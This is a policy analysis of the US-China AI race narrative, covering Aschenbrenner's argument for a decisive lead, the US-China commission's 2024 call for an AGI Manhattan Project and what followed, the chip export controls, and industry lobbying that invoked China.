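Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely. Losing control of any system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers would be catastrophic. To get so far ahead before rivals could respond, its builders would have to improve it extremely fast, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger in alignment comes from speed. He would say that a leader has room to slow down, but slowing down uses up the lead the advantage depends on.

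On these assumptions, the two governments face an assurance problem, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would. The assumptions lead to this result only if both governments think winning would be bad for the winner. A government that trusted its engineers to control superintelligence, and expected to survive the race, might still want to build it while its rival held back.

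### What defenders of racing answer

Aschenbrenner opposes a pause because he thinks it would not last. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have overwhelmed the other through a crash programme. Under a ban on all nuclear weapons, the first country to cheat would gain enormous power. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be similar, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. Each side would be too tempted to cheat, and too afraid that the other was already cheating, for the ban to hold.

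Defenders of racing also doubt that anyone could verify a pause, since AI research is much harder to detect than missiles. Katzke and Futerman agree that states could not police AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are almost indistinguishable and inspectors would learn too many unrelated secrets. They propose limiting only the largest general-purpose projects, which need data centres big enough for satellites to spot. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add more checks. Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification need not be perfect, because if both sides dread the race, each needs only reasonable confidence that the other is complying.

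Much of this depends on whether superintelligence will require huge data centres. If it does, neither country can easily hide a project, so a treaty would be easier to verify and a race would be more likely to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Cheaper training would also weaken the case for racing, because an American lead would be harder to keep.

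Their proposal deals better with secret cheating than with a sudden, open breach. If both countries stopped just short of superintelligence and kept their data centres and staff, either could resume work and might build it within months. A treaty with a much lower limit would give more warning, but it would also ban more systems that people want for ordinary purposes.

The other main defence is that a lead buys time for safety work. The research that Hatz reviews offers some support for this. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, but investing in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studied the Manhattan Project, argues that even with wartime security, ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He concludes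 that researchers should not leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can try to preserve a general technological advantage over China without a crash programme to build superintelligence. They describe preserving that advantage as the dominant aim in Washington in late 2024. A congressional commission had by then recommended a crash programme.

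### What the Manhattan Project analogy can and cannot support

Aschenbrenner first uses the Manhattan Project as an example of governments acting slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but Enrico Fermi, who would build the first nuclear reactor, initially received only $6,000 for his research. An American committee then spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be just as late in grasping AGI. This use of the analogy requires only that governments tend to react slowly to scientific warnings, and he also cites the early weeks of Covid as evidence that they do.

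Other parallels between AI and nuclear weapons hold up reasonably well. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common justifications for the comparison are the scale of the possible harm, the technologies' origins in scientific breakthroughs, and their mix of civilian and military uses. The works also list large differences. Nuclear weapons depend on physical materials that inspectors can track, and states controlled their development from an early stage. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies dominate the field, and there has been no AI event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because past failures offer warnings and past proposals make ambitious ideas easier to discuss.

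Aschenbrenner also needs the Manhattan Project analogy to support a secret national project, which makes most sense when a rival cannot easily reproduce some difficult step. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a forum post by someone who works at an AI start-up, raises the question of which step that would be for AGI. One candidate is scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through longer tasks, but a few engineers at the start-up built an effective version in a few months. Soviet spies also obtained key information from the Manhattan Project itself, despite its secrecy.

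The American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 is the nearest precedent for the lead Aschenbrenner wants, and it did not lead to a settlement. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, note that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would give a more complete advantage than a handful of early atomic bombs, but then he could no longer use the monopoly as a precedent to support his argument.

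Aschenbrenner also describes nuclear nonproliferation as a model for the deal he would offer after winning. In his account, American leadership, backed by military power, brought other countries into a system that shared the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues instead think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The Baruch Plan had failed while only the United States had the bomb. If they are right, the nuclear precedent supports a bargain between two vulnerable powers, whereas Aschenbrenner plans to negotiate after one of them is no longer vulnerable.

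## What did the US–China commission recommend in 2024, and what came of it?

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a national programme to build AGI, similar to the project he had predicted. The request came at the top of the commission's annual report. It made the rivalry framing formal advice to Congress, in a text that outsiders could check.

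### An adviser with no power to decide

Congress created the commission in October 2000, when it was normalizing trade with China. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner interviewed in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, says legislators approved the trade measures but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The four party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of the twelve members. Kuiken worked for the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, who appointed him. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, appointed Leland Miller, whose company China Beige Book tracks the Chinese economy. The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, appointed Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official for Asia, to his current term, according to the commission's *Commission Members* page. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

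The commission's *Recommendations* page describes its job as reporting every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for American national security. Nobody asked the commissioners to study AI as such. A body with that job tends to notice a technology when China has it or wants it, which explains some of what the 2024 report left out.

Congress can ignore the commission's advice, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that it often does. The firm describes the commission as generally hardline. Kuiken thinks the commission has more influence. He told ChinaTalk that it came up with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology firms, although Congress had not passed the bill when he spoke. Miller describes the commissioners' task as looking further ahead than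 busy legislators can. The firm and Kuiken can both be right if the commission's influence comes mainly from introducing ideas, some of which appear in legislation years later.

### What the commission asked for

The 2024 report contained 32 recommendations. In the first, the commissioners called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They then asked for two specific measures:

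- Congress should give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- The secretary of defense should give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. A supplier has to fill a DX-rated order ahead of its other work, so the project would have first call on scarce chips or electrical equipment.

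That is nearly the whole proposal. The commissioners named no budget, deadline or head of the project, and did not decide who would own the finished system. Aschenbrenner had imagined merged laboratories and a few hundred researchers at a secure site, but the commission proposed neither. When Axios asked in February 2025 what the project would involve, Kuiken said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had both been contracts with industry.

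Companies did build much of the Manhattan Project, but they worked in secret under the Army's command to make a weapon. A large procurement programme is more like Apollo. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes someone on X who found it telling that the commissioners hadn't called for an Apollo project. If Kuiken's description is accurate, the name "Manhattan Project" suggested something more drastic than he had in mind, and officials in Beijing had only that name and a few lines of text to go on.

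The commission's definition of AGI also combined two different standards, as Lovely points out. It described systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that matched an ordinary person at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. The choice between them determines when the programme would be finished and how dangerous its product would be. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a later staff paper on China's AI strategy, repeats the definition in its glossary.

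Lovely found other mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". He thinks they show that the commissioners were out of their depth. The mistakes are embarrassing in a document meant to guide national policy, but they don't prove the commission wrong about China.

### The evidence that China was racing

When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Reuters published the claim unchallenged, and Lovely checked the report for its basis. In 793 pages with 344 endnotes, he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The rest of the report contained little about what China wanted from AI beyond making its industry robust to American restrictions.

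The commission had the means to find out more. It usually holds six public hearings a year, and it heard 50 expert witnesses in the 2025 cycle, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. If a witness in 2024 had described a Chinese crash programme for AGI, the commissioners would have had good reason to cite that testimony next to their top recommendation.

Lovely also offered evidence that China was not racing to build AGI. China's national AI plan of 2017 aims for world leadership by 2030, a goal that American officials often quote. But its target for the size of the industry, one trillion yuan, was only slightly more ambitious than a current market forecast for China. Lovely reads this as ordinary industrial policy, since people who expect AGI tend to expect far greater growth. This part of his case is weaker, because a plan written five years before ChatGPT is poor evidence of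 what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, and a government with a secret AGI programme would not publish its targets. Lovely says he cannot rule out a Chinese race, but argues that the commission would have published any evidence it had of one. Later testimony has mostly supported his reading. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

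He compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim, which was used to justify a large military build-up, and intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles against dozens of American ones. The comparison is a fair warning that an unproven claim can drive policy. But Helberg's claim was harder to disprove, because it was about China's intentions rather than hardware that better intelligence could count. China could also decide to race later, perhaps because Washington had announced that it would.

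### How the commissioners defended it

Schriver and Kuiken gave their fullest public defence in the Axios interview, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors and officials with a model close to the best American ones. Kuiken said that when he first proposed the idea, he told his fellow commissioners to assume that they might at any time be "surprised at how advanced China is", though he did not claim to know that China was racing. He told them not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

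This is a better argument than Helberg's because it doesn't depend on a fact that nobody had established. It treats the race as an insurance problem. Preparing for a Chinese programme that turns out not to exist wastes money, but failing to prepare for a real one could be fatal. DeepSeek's model came out two months after the report, too late to be evidence for the recommendation, but it gave Kuiken's warning some support by showing that Chinese engineers could surprise Washington. It did not show that they, or their government, were trying to build AGI.

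Whether the project is worthwhile as insurance, however, depends partly on the risk that the project itself goes wrong. Kuiken's rule of assuming the worst when the evidence is uncertain applies to loss of control as well as to China, so someone who followed it consistently would prepare for both. The proposal may also encourage the Chinese race for AGI that it is meant to insure against. After November 2024, Chinese planners who reasoned as Kuiken did could point to an American government commission publicly calling for a race, which is stronger evidence than the commission could cite about China.

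Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control. He replied that most people would rather the American government had AGI, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. His first answer addressed who should own the system, not whether its owners could control it. His second acknowledged the danger but put off dealing with it until after the project had started, when there may not be time to deal with an uncontrolled system.

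Schriver answered similarly on regulation. He said the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules, and that he would worry more if Americans were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Axios edited and condensed the interview, so the commissioners may have said more about safety than it published.

Lovely complained that the commission wanted a race to superintelligence with no plan for controlling it, and other critics observed that the 2024 recommendation never mentions AI safety or alignment. They are correct about the AGI proposal, which covers the programme, the contracts and the priority rating but includes no safety tests, alignment research or conditions for stopping the work. The commission's mandate excuses some of this, since a report on economic ties with China has no obligation to discuss extinction. But the mandate did not oblige the commissioners to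 recommend building AGI either, and having done so, they can reasonably be asked how to keep it safe.

The episode is suggestive but limited evidence that rivalry crowded out the view of AGI as a shared threat. In the interview, a question about losing control of AGI got an answer about China, which is the kind of substitution that claim describes. The evidence on policy is thinner, since nothing indicates that the commissioners considered a safety measure and then dropped it.

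### The 2025 report and the classified recommendation

In February 2025 Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up, but Congress set up no AGI programme over the following year. In securitization theory's terms, the commissioners had made a securitizing move on behalf of the United States but had not received a formal mandate from Congress, the audience that could grant one.

The commission's next report came out in November 2025 with 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as key. AGI does not appear in the published text of any of the ten. However, the second is a single sentence referring readers to a classified annex for a proposal on "advanced technology competition" with China, which may concern AGI, chips or something else. The safest conclusion is that the commission stopped promoting the AGI project in public.

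The commission made a similar argument about quantum computing the following year. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* includes a "Quantum First" goal for the United States to achieve a useful advantage in quantum computing by 2030. Quantum computers could eventually break much of the encryption that protects data worldwide. The commissioners wrote that a lead in the field could have irreversible consequences and that, for the purposes of the recommendation, the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" and is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had described the same presumption about AGI, but only in an interview. This time the commissioners put it in the recommendation, so readers could see that it was an assumption.

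### The Genesis Mission

A few days after that report, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order may look like a response to the commission, which had asked for a Manhattan Project for AI a year earlier.

The order gives the work to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the original Manhattan Project. The department is to combine the government's supercomputers and huge scientific datasets into one platform, then use it to train models for scientific research and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The order lists fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, but does not set AGI as a goal.

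It also lacks the commission's strongest measures. The commission wanted dedicated funds and multiyear contracts, but an executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress provides. The order also did not give the AI industry a DX rating. Private companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later joined as partners, which fits Kuiken's loose description of contracts with industry. However, they joined a science programme and kept control of their most advanced models.

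The Genesis Mission overlaps more with the commission's proposal in what it might lead to. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would come from automating research, which the mission attempts to do. But he meant research on AI itself, because only that would let each generation of systems speed up the next, and a system that designs better battery materials does not do this. The mission and the proposal both invoke the Manhattan Project and treat America as being in a technological race, but the commission's main request, a national effort to acquire AGI, remained unmet.

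### AI in the 2026 report

By March 2026 the commission's own staff were describing a different contest. Luong writes that China's theory of AI leadership rests on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model. Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge little, so that factories, researchers and foreign customers use the models and supply data that improves them. The paper leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because American export controls limit its chip supply. It also distinguishes AGI from the Chinese term usually translated as "general AI", which in official documents means broadly capable systems for raising productivity.

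If this is right, an American crash programme could succeed and still leave China ahead in the contest Luong describes, over whose models and technical standards the world uses. A staff paper does not bind the commissioners, who could reply that one sufficiently powerful system would make market share irrelevant. But it does not support Helberg's picture of a rival racing towards AGI.

Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI project to Axios, were by then chair and vice chair. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's bid to control the AI industry "from wafer to weights", meaning from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, counts 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and does not mention AGI. The commission had asked Congress in 2025 to restore Radio Free Asia's funding,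 but that gives the outlet no motive to omit AGI. A short summary could leave out a minor recommendation on AGI, but it would be much less likely to miss one as prominent as that of 2024.

| | 2025 key recommendations | 2026 recommendations, as Radio Free Asia summarizes them |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Absent from the published text; one recommendation is classified | No mention |
| Advanced chips | Track exported chips; rent the more powerful ones through the cloud instead of selling them; refuse licences that officials now only presume to deny | Make exporters prove that sales to China will not use up chipmaking and AI capacity that the United States needs |
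| Chinese AI models | None | Independent security assessments and time-limited approval for sensitive uses, with more disclosure of a model's origins |
| Personal data | Assess how much of Americans' sensitive data China has obtained from computers and phones seized in raids on scam centres, and how it could use that data | Require consent for sales, and ban transfers of sensitive data to people under Chinese jurisdiction even with consent |
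| A national race to a breakthrough | Quantum computing by 2030 | No mention |

The 2026 proposal on chip exports would give American buyers some of the priority that the DX rating would have given them. When American companies are short of advanced wafers, the fast memory that AI chips need or the packaging that joins chips and memory, it would keep those supplies from going to China. The commission thus still wanted American AI developers to come first, but it no longer publicly tied that preference to a plan for building AGI.

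The commission's account of the military danger had also become more specific. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report, the commissioners found that the People's Liberation Army was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. Investigators can check these claims against purchase records and customer lists. The commissioners also judged that China still had far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls.

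The 2026 list includes independent assessment of AI models, which the 2024 proposal lacked. But the recommendation concerns Chinese models with openly published weights, and it addresses risks to data and network security when Americans use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. American companies building the most capable systems would not have to submit to these assessments.

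## Why did Washington's China coalition take up AGI so readily?

The commission that asked for an AGI programme in 2024 was one of many bodies in Washington whose job was to watch China. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians of both parties had spent about five years building laws, committees and careers around technological competition with Beijing, and that work already covered AI. AGI gave them a stronger reason to continue it. People who feared AGI as a danger to everyone had very few laws, committees or careers of their own to build on.

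### Committees, laws and votes

In January 2023 the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Commerce Department could already restrict exports on national security grounds without a new act of Congress. An official who came to believe that China might win through AI could therefore act within months.

Officials who feared that any country's AGI might escape human control had no agency with authority over AI models and no law written for the purpose. When President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government in 2023, his administration had to rely on a national security law, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Because the requirement came from an executive order, Trump could revoke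 it on his first day back in office.

The China coalition also had votes in both parties. In August 2022 Biden signed two large spending laws. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized American chip factories and which its backers presented as an answer to China, had won 17 Republican votes in the Senate, while the climate law had won none. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) calls competition with China essentially the only effective way to get support from both parties for government spending. That is too strong, but the Senate votes show why a company seeking public money might believe it.

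### From Beijing's 2017 plan to the 2022 chip controls

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council published its plan for world leadership in AI. As *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out, the plan's drafters blamed a shortage of "high-end chips" for China's lag in AI. American officials targeted that shortage in 2022.

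The early alarm about China concerned the AI of the day, in products and weapons, and had little to do with AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation published in May 2026, traces this alarm through the companies and officials who repeated it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

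Congress had by then set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners wanted a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The report's list of outside contributors also includes a critic of the arms-race theory, Paul Scharre, who published *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* the same year.

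Several people from this circle then went into government. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, much of the work behind the export controls goes back to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and in the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the NSCAI. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, advised Biden's White House on technology. A few people's beliefs can have a large influence when the group working on a policy is small. Even in December 2024, after two years of controls, Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the people who had thought deeply about AI export policy as a "small group".

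The Biden administration announced the controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls them a landmark in US–China relations. They stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and were also intended to keep China from making its own. According to Lawfare, the rule barred Americans from providing services at Chinese plants that made advanced memory chips, for instance, and barred American suppliers from selling China anything meant for developing or producing its own chipmaking tools.

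Earlier rules had blocked sales only to military buyers, but the new ones covered the whole country. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that this was because China's policy of merging civilian and military industry hid the final user, and resellers had reliably got chips to the army. The aim had changed too. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in certain key technologies and wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

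Chhabra, who by 2025 was head of national security policy at Anthropic, spoke frankly about how officials had explained the chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that language models and where they were heading had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that it was easiest for people to understand that the chips went into computers that model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He agreed that this was true, though not on a scale that the controls would really affect. His interviewer estimated that perhaps half a percent to two percent of the chips went directly to such work.

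So some of the officials who wrote the controls were already thinking about much more powerful AI, but they justified the controls with a familiar military threat. In securitization theory's terms, they chose the claim their audience would accept. Chhabra was speaking three years later for a company that wants strict controls, so he had a reason to present the policy as far-sighted, but no reason to volunteer that the main public justification was a minor reason for it.

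Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who thinks the controls have failed, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a concern in 2021 and 2022 with the misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed" into a focus on China, which might misuse AI or reach AGI first. If he is right, the change began before the public had heard much about either danger. But the earlier concern wasn't quite the shared-threat view, because misuse is something people do with a system they control, and a government worried about misuse will naturally ask which people might do it.

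### AGI becomes the prize

After ChatGPT, the belief spread among Washington's AI specialists that AGI was near and that its first owner would gain lasting dominance. Both ideas are at the core of Aschenbrenner's essays, and both make a lead in chips more valuable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the resulting strategy as one effort in which export controls push China back while investment at home is meant to "catapult the United States" towards AGI.

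In January 2025, days before Biden left office, Axios reporters summarized what his senior officials had told them privately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but "every move, every risk" was meant to keep China from getting there first. Loss of control is not among the concerns listed. The officials may have mentioned it and the reporters left it out of a short article, and officials on their way out had reason to sound tough. But they were speaking privately, and what they said matches their policy. That same month, the administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips.

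### What companies got from the race

Defence contractors were among the first to gain. Palantir, which supplies AI software to militaries, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Transformer reports, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The companies may have believed what they said, and the Pentagon might have bought their products even without their urging.

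In 2017, before Washington took AGI seriously, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the US–China commission called for an American project in almost the same words.

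Companies and investors also used China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It was the first American bill of its kind and gave people worried about loss of control a rare chance at a binding rule. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

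Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence that competition with China crowded out safety measures. Lobbyists cited China, but Newsom's stated objection was to the bill's design, which covered only the largest models and did not account for how risky their uses were. The lobbying may have influenced him without appearing in his reasons, but a desire to protect a large local industry would explain the veto equally well.

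OpenAI made fuller use of the theme in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Its submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. The copyright request shows how far the argument could be stretched, because whether developers must pay novelists directly affects their costs but affects national security indirectly at most.

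In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs and funds the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warn that the United States is in an AI race with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists on the existential threat from AI in spring 2026, the project's chief executive accused him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, calls China "an all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down.

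Much of this evidence comes from an article in Transformer, which has a stake in the story. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also pays for the programme that employs the article's author, and it funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two institutions that the article describes as influences on Biden's policy. The article discloses these ties. It probably leans towards the view that racing harms safety, though it also criticises the foundation's own grantees. Much of it draws on a working paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of them Transformer's editor, so the two should be treated as one source. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the working paper as unpublished and dates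 it to 28 April 2026. The article and the working paper document well who said what and who gained, but they do not show that the lobbying changed any particular decision.

### Two ways to win

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials still saw AI as a race with China but changed the policy. On the day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Biden's officials had treated the race as a reason to hold China back, and Sacks also saw it as a reason to remove rules at home.

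The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, set "global dominance" as the goal. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres and power supplies faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. The administration also wanted other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. Sacks said on his podcast that winning meant "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". In May, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, he had justified selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the need "to win the AI race".

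The disagreement over chips comes partly from a disagreement over AGI. If AGI is close and brings permanent dominance, selling China the hardware to build it is reckless, even at a good price. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's White House advisers on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". On that view, AI is a market in which the seller with the most customers wins, so it makes sense to sell to China. Nvidia and Sacks argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to build their own. Chhabra replied that in one industry after another, China has bought a technology until it could make its own, then pushed the foreign supplier out.

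In 2025 the administration moved towards letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is about six times as powerful as the chip he had previously discussed selling, and the government's share rose to 25 percent. According to WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026), Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, said he would oppose the sales if shown that they would speed up China's military development. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, had asked during an earlier round of the debate whether the government would next sell aircraft carriers and take a cut.

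Companies split as well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a conference that selling such chips was "mortgaging our future as a country", as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay controlled but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology. Senator Ted Cruz told the same conference that beating China should take priority over regulating AI.

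By 2026 the administration itself was split. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump had been willing to ignore the China hawks among his officials because he wanted to keep the AI boom going and improve relations with Beijing. In November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China, his administration issued a rule tightening the controls. Both sides said they wanted to beat China, and loss of control over AI played almost no part in their argument.

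### The argument for dropping safety rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the domestic half of this policy in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Unlike the many critics who dispute that there is a race, Abiri accepts that there is one, which makes his argument harder for a China hawk to dismiss. He identifies three things that would have to be true for deregulation to help win the race.

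The argument for racing depends on a lead that lasts. Abiri notes that the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. If rivals catch up in months, a country that gives up safety rules gets a brief advantage in exchange for a lasting risk. But his figures measure test scores, and a country can match another's scores with far fewer chips to run its models. A defender of racing would say that the chip lead is the one that counts and has lasted longer.

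The claim that regulation would lose the race also assumes that it would slow developers down considerably. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, and that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. He also points to environmental standards, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because emission standards created demand for a product that buyers could see and compare, whereas a duty to test a model for dangerous behaviour creates no such market. Its benefits to the developer are therefore less obvious. But the burden of a testing rule like SB 1047's could be small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and people who say regulation would lose the race rarely estimate that burden.

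Finally, racing without rules would have to make the country safer overall. Abiri argues that it would make the country less safe at every stage. In the near term it would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, and after that it would spread the ability to make biological weapons. In the long term it would push governments to deploy AGI systems that they cannot control, which is the same danger the shared-threat view describes, presented here as a matter of national interest.

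The clearest attempt to put the Regulation Sacrifice into law was a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, and the House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban failed even though it had the China argument, industry support and a sympathetic president behind it. Many opponents were defending states' rights or protections for children and artists, so the vote is weak evidence about support for the shared-threat view. But it shows that the China argument can lose when a measure threatens things voters already care about.

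### Fear, existing tools and money

Sincere fear of China explains the 2022 controls better than commercial interest does. The administration imposed them weeks before ChatGPT came out. A speaker in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* recalls that few people outside the laboratories then accepted that more data and computing power would keep making models stronger. The controls also cost Nvidia and AMD sales in a large market. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of the academic and policy literature, likewise finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the Cold War framing because they saw AI as both a civilian and a military technology.

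The tools available, rather than fear, best explain why the policy targeted China, even though some of the people behind the controls had thought of AI as a danger to everyone. A president can stop a shipment of chips to Shanghai by changing a regulation. To stop an American company from training a dangerous model, he would have needed new powers from Congress and would have had to fight an industry that both parties admired. Officials who worried about both China and AI itself could act only on the first worry, and each success made the next step against China easier.

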